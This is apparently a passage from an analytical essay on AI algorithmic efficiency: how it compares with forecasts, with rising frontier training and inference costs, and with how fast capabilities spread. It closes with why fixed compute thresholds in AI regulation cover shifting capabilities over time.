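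The forecast's efficiency rate was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year (3.0/1.3). On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of that error came from the ImageNet trend and about 30% from Cotra's decision to slow it, so the forecast would still have been much too slow without her adjustment. Physical compute accounts for a bit less than a quarter of the total error in effective compute.

Alexander attributes the low ImageNet rate to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. This can explain only part of the gap, because the rate varies little with the target except near the highest accuracies. The later figure also comes from language models rather than image classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu's measurement of image recognition, published two years after Cotra's report, would have given a better forecast. Its nine-month halving time means 2.5-fold progress a year, though with wide uncertainty.

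It is also too early to measure the error in years. Alexander judges the forecast mainly against newer forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, rather than against the arrival of transformative AI. He reports that Epoch AI's figures move the date in Tom Davidson's related model from 2043 to 2030. But Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate, so faster growth in effective compute explains only part of the change.

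A 2023 forecast by Epoch AI also began with image recognition, but used Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It then multiplied that rate by a factor to account for differences between image recognition and transformative AI. Based on the values in its appendix, the median factor was about two-thirds, which reduces progress to about 1.8-fold a year. That is only slightly faster than the original ImageNet trend, yet the forecast's median date for transformative AI was 2029, more than 20 years before Cotra's. Much of that gap must come from assumptions about spending, hardware and the compute required.

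Epoch AI also gave its inputs ranges instead of single values and limited the total gain from algorithms, typically to about five orders of magnitude. Its forecast was very uncertain, with a 10% chance of a date by 2025 and a 10% chance of a date after 2084 or never. Cotra's model used single values for the rate of efficiency gains and the halving time of compute prices. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in an early critique that this made the model overconfident. According to Alexander, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

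Later forecasters kept using effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model used Cotra's method for estimating the compute required, but added the effect of AI systems speeding up research. In such models, the rate of efficiency gains can change as AI improves, so a past trend only sets the starting point.

### What current estimates measure

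Current estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 30% a year to sixfold a year, mainly because they count different things as algorithms.

The highest central estimate comes from the combined capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The formula is

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of k was 0.168, so getting the same improvement from compute alone would require ln F to rise by 0.297/0.168 ≈ 1.77, which is a factor of about 6. Total capability rose by 0.55 a year, so algorithms account for slightly more than half.

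The range around this estimate is 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20-fold. The estimate also leaves out compute used at inference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can therefore appear more efficient partly because they use more compute on each answer.

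Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. Amodei started from his team's 2020 result of about 1.68-fold a year, which matches the ImageNet trend. He thought progress had probably sped up since, and noted that the older figure left out gains from better hardware and from using it more efficiently. His fourfold estimate seems to include at least some of those gains, so multiplying it by the growth in physical compute could count them twice.

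Byrnes argues that the learning methods themselves have improved much more slowly. He estimates that progress since 2018 amounts to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year, excluding the invention of the transformer and the later correction in how developers divide compute between network size and data. This includes roughly threefold from mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold from several smaller changes and perhaps twofold from others that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. He treats better training data, longer inputs and reinforcement learning as separate kinds of progress.

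The 30% figure matches Cotra's assumption, but that doesn't fix the problem with her forecast. A forecast of when a capability will arrive has to include every improvement that reduces the compute needed, whether it comes from the network, the data or a new stage of training. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the forecast has to include that growth too, even though it requires no new invention.

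Byrnes says he isn't an expert on training language models, and he raised his estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold after readers commented on an earlier version. One reader listed many newer techniques and argued that one of them, the Muon optimiser, roughly halves the compute needed by itself. Gundlach replied that their study covered only the period up to mid-2023, so it deliberately left out many of these. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning counts as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a larger one trained without it. The disagreement is partly about what to call these improvements, but it matters for a forecast because some may be harder to repeat than others.

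Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy that trains a small language model. Matching GPT-2's performance on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 with nanochat seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests dividing this reduction into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better data.

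Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, and Byrnes offers the rest as a plausible explanation. Removing the hardware gain alone still leaves a gain of about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate is somewhat faster than the ImageNet trend, well below the threefold rate for language models and far above 30% a year. It applies only to GPT-2's modest performance, so gains for more capable models may be larger.

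| Estimate | Gain per year | Performance held fixed | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | Fewer operations in training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold, range 1 to 50 | Combined score on 38 tests | Anything that raises scores without more training compute |
| Amodei, quoted by Byrnes | about 4-fold | Scores on tasks such as coding | Better methods and probably better use of hardware |
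| Byrnes | about 1.3-fold | Not precisely defined | Learning methods, excluding data and the two largest changes |
| Nanochat, after removing hardware costs | about 1.9-fold | GPT-2's score on knowledge and reasoning tests | Methods, data and better use of hardware |

### Efficiency and growth in capability

None of these rates directly shows how fast AI becomes more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). It doesn't measure how long a model can work alone. In early 2025 the longest horizon was around 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

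By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model was up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow about 10-fold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. Estimates for individual models are very uncertain. In January 2026, for example, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

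The tenfold growth in horizons and the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute are similar only by coincidence, because horizons measure the length of tasks and effective compute measures an amount of arithmetic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a scale that connects them. On that scale, the overall rise in capability corresponds to horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year. Algorithmic progress alone, with training compute held fixed, would make horizons grow about threefold a year. This conversion uses models released up to 2025, before most of the recent acceleration.

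Figures from OpenAI show why it matters whether a study measures prediction or performance on tasks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' log-perplexity on text before any later training for particular uses. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

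Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity, a measure of text prediction, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet the combined test scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5. Much of this progress came from later training and longer reasoning, so an efficiency estimate based only on text prediction would have missed it. The recent acceleration in prediction may be partly an artefact of a small test set or of changes in how the models split up text. Even if it is real, it reflects both better algorithms and more compute.

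An 11-week METR study of Anthropic's internal data, summarised in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives more direct evidence of faster progress at one company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out extra compute as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. If this is right, a forecast that assumes a constant rate from past data will underestimate progress for as long as AI keeps speeding up research. But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

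Progress on tests may also overstate progress in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test tasks are unusually tidy because a program has to be able to score them. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter research tasks than METR's trend suggests. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's measurements predicted.

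## Cheaper old capabilities and costlier new ones

Training a network to a fixed accuracy has become much cheaper since 2012, while training the best available AI system has become much more expensive. The cost of training frontier language models, the most capable of their time, rises about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Both trends can occur together because efficiency gains make old capabilities cheaper and also allow those who spend most to develop new ones.

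### One gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions, from money to operations and from operations to performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h gives the number of operations a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. If hardware or algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount can also train a better model, which they call the performance effect.

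Suppose a capability costs $90 million to train and efficiency improves threefold each year. One developer spends $90 million on each training run and another spends $10 million. The last two columns show what each budget is worth at year 0 prices.

| Year | Cost of the original capability | Worth of the $10 million budget | Worth of the $90 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90 million | $10 million | $90 million |
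| 1 | $30 million | $30 million | $270 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $90 million | $810 million |

The smaller developer reaches the original capability after two years. By then, the larger one can train a model that would have cost $810 million at the start. The larger developer still has nine times the smaller one's budget and a two-year lead.

In practice, the largest developers also raise their budgets. If the larger budget grew 3.5-fold a year, by year 2 it would be worth about $9.9 billion at year 0 prices, or 110 times as much as the smaller one. The smaller developer would need about three years to match the model its competitor trained in year 1, and longer for each later model. The gap would widen further if efficiency gains grow with scale, or if the leaders keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in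 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

A leading developer's advantage shrinks as performance on a task nears its useful limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now barely helps the leader on that task, and everyone else can catch up.

### A warning from 2020

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,058 papers to estimate how much more compute higher accuracy takes. On ImageNet, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, measured as the inverse of the error rate, so halving the error would take 2⁹ = 512 times as much compute. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which means halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much. Compute explained only 43% of the variation between networks.

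Few papers on other tasks gave operation counts, so Thompson and colleagues used the capacity of the training hardware instead (number of processors × speed × time). By this measure, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet and about 50 for object detection. With an exponent of 50, reducing the error by a tenth takes nearly 200 times as much compute.

In theory the exponent could be as low as four. Neural networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the two have to grow together. Compute is proportional to their product, so doubling the number of examples quadruples the compute. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, and halving it takes four times as many examples and 16 times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues saw the gap between this limit and the measured exponents as a sign that much better methods might exist.

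They then projected what lower error rates would require. These are the results from the more optimistic of their two formulas, rounded to powers of ten:

| Test | Error in 2020 | Target | Compute in 2020 | Compute for the target | Cost of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | $100 billion |
| COCO (detection) | 46.7% | 30% | 10²³ FLOP | 10³² FLOP | $1,000 trillion |

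Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that progress would stall unless researchers found far more efficient methods. Their data contained some evidence of such progress, since three years of better algorithms helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. That is equivalent to halving the compute needed about every 11 months, but their projections don't include it as a separate effect.

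### What happened next

Object detection has since improved more than the projection would allow. The best version of GTR, the 2026 detector, scores 59.4 on COCO, an error of 40.6% by Thompson and colleagues' measure. With an exponent of 50, cutting the error from 46.7% to that level should have taken about 1,100 times as much compute, or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, no AI model of any kind used that much before February 2025. GTR almost certainly needed far less, even including the training of DINOv3, the large vision model it learned from. Methods have evidently improved, as Thompson and colleagues had hoped.

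In AI as a whole, a frontier training run now takes about a tenth of the compute that the ImageNet projection called for. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with almost 10²⁷ FLOP, over 50 million times as much as GPT-1 in 2018, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. At the prices behind the 2020 projections, the same amount of compute would have cost about $10 billion. Cheaper computing made such a run more affordable, but OpenAI also had to spend far more than anyone did on a training run in 2020. Unlike a slightly better ImageNet score, a general-purpose model can earn that money back from many kinds of work.

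The growth has been uneven. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year, so training costs have grown about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5. But Epoch AI reports that the final training run of GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing OpenAI's earlier trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

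### The price of running a model

Language models have also become cheaper to use for old capabilities and more expensive for new ones. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated the cost of testing each model from archived prices, dated April 2024 to November 2025, and the amount of text the model processed and produced. The amount matters because reasoning models write so much that they can cost more per question even if each word is cheaper.

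Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On competition mathematics, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year.

To estimate how much of this came from algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to its cost. Among these models, the price of a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year, and dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a 3.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms. This estimate depends heavily on counting only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone should have brought.

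The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance, as it does in image recognition. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model had the top score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. If computing an answer becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as much computation, the best answer costs ten times as much as before. Their estimates for top models rest on only five to seven models per test, so the exact rates are uncertain.

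### Total spending on compute

Whether efficiency reduces total spending depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. If the price of a task falls tenfold, spending halves if people use it five times as much and doubles if they use it 20 times as much. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares AI to James Watt's steam engine and argues that each tenfold fall in price expands the market more than tenfold, so total energy use rises even as each answer takes less energy.

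Spending on compute has risen. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Trends in AI*. Performance per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

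These figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became able to do more kinds of work, and companies invested because they expected future profits, so spending might have risen even if efficiency had improved more slowly.

Efficiency is more likely to save money when the amount of work is fixed. A factory that inspects 10,000 parts a day, and already finds nearly all the faulty ones, can run a more efficient detector on a cheaper computer. It has little reason to inspect each part ten times. Many uses of image recognition are like this, although people also install more cameras when detectors are cheaper. Customers of general-purpose AI still pay for better answers and find new uses, and spending has so far risen as efficiency improved, so the argument for a strong rebound is more convincing there.

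### How soon one graphics card catches up

The access effect applies to running models as well as training them. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long it takes before a model as good as the best one available can run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

The main constraint is memory. The card has 29.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes). Epoch AI set aside 6.6 for the model's record of the text it is working on and 2 for other software. It assumed that each parameter takes 0.54 bytes, after compression to about 4 bits. The remaining memory then holds a model of about 40 billion parameters. The average lag behind the best model of any size was:

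| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (combined tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The lag in ordinary use may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Long answers also need more memory. With 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) instead of the assumed 8,000, the record of the text takes up about 15 gibibytes, which leaves room for a model with only about 25 billion parameters.

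The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier, although most people can't run the largest ones at home. Epoch AI found that they have lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The lag was somewhat longer for hacking and other cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

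These lags are much shorter than the two years in the invented example because the owner of a gaming card doesn't have to train a model. A company with a large budget trains the model and then gives the parameters away.

Object detection spread in the same way. Redmon and colleagues published YOLO's code and its trained networks, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could detect objects in live video without paying for the training. Redmon and Farhadi ended their 2018 YOLOv3 paper by asking what people would do with detectors now that they had them. They hoped for harmless uses such as counting zebras in a national park, but pointed out that much of the funding for vision research came from the military and from companies that collect personal data. In February 2020, Redmon wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military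 uses and privacy risks.

### Rules based on training compute

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as a proxy for risk and cites the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But a fixed threshold covers different capabilities as efficiency improves.

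Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and efficiency improves threefold a year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so new models with that capability will soon fall below the threshold. But growing budgets will also push more models above it. Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

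Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep covering the same capability, but they would soon have to supervise many small developers. Lee (2025) found in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one data center could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month. A relative threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. Epoch AI, for example, defines frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they are released. But a rule based on that definition would not cover smaller models that later gained the same dangerous capabilities.

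Training compute can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 even though its final training run was smaller. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and warn that similar specialised models could help people design biological weapons. The main stage of YOLO's training took around 10¹⁸ FLOP by the earlier estimate, a hundred million times less than 10²⁶. No practical compute threshold would have covered the surveillance and military uses that worried Redmon, so rules against those uses would have to apply to them directly.

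A threshold is better suited to finding the developers likely to discover a new capability first. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments make these developers test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, then use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. If the developers release their models' parameters, that time may be only a few months. Otherwise, it depends on how quickly others can afford the training or find a cheaper method. Where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting the capability before it spreads.
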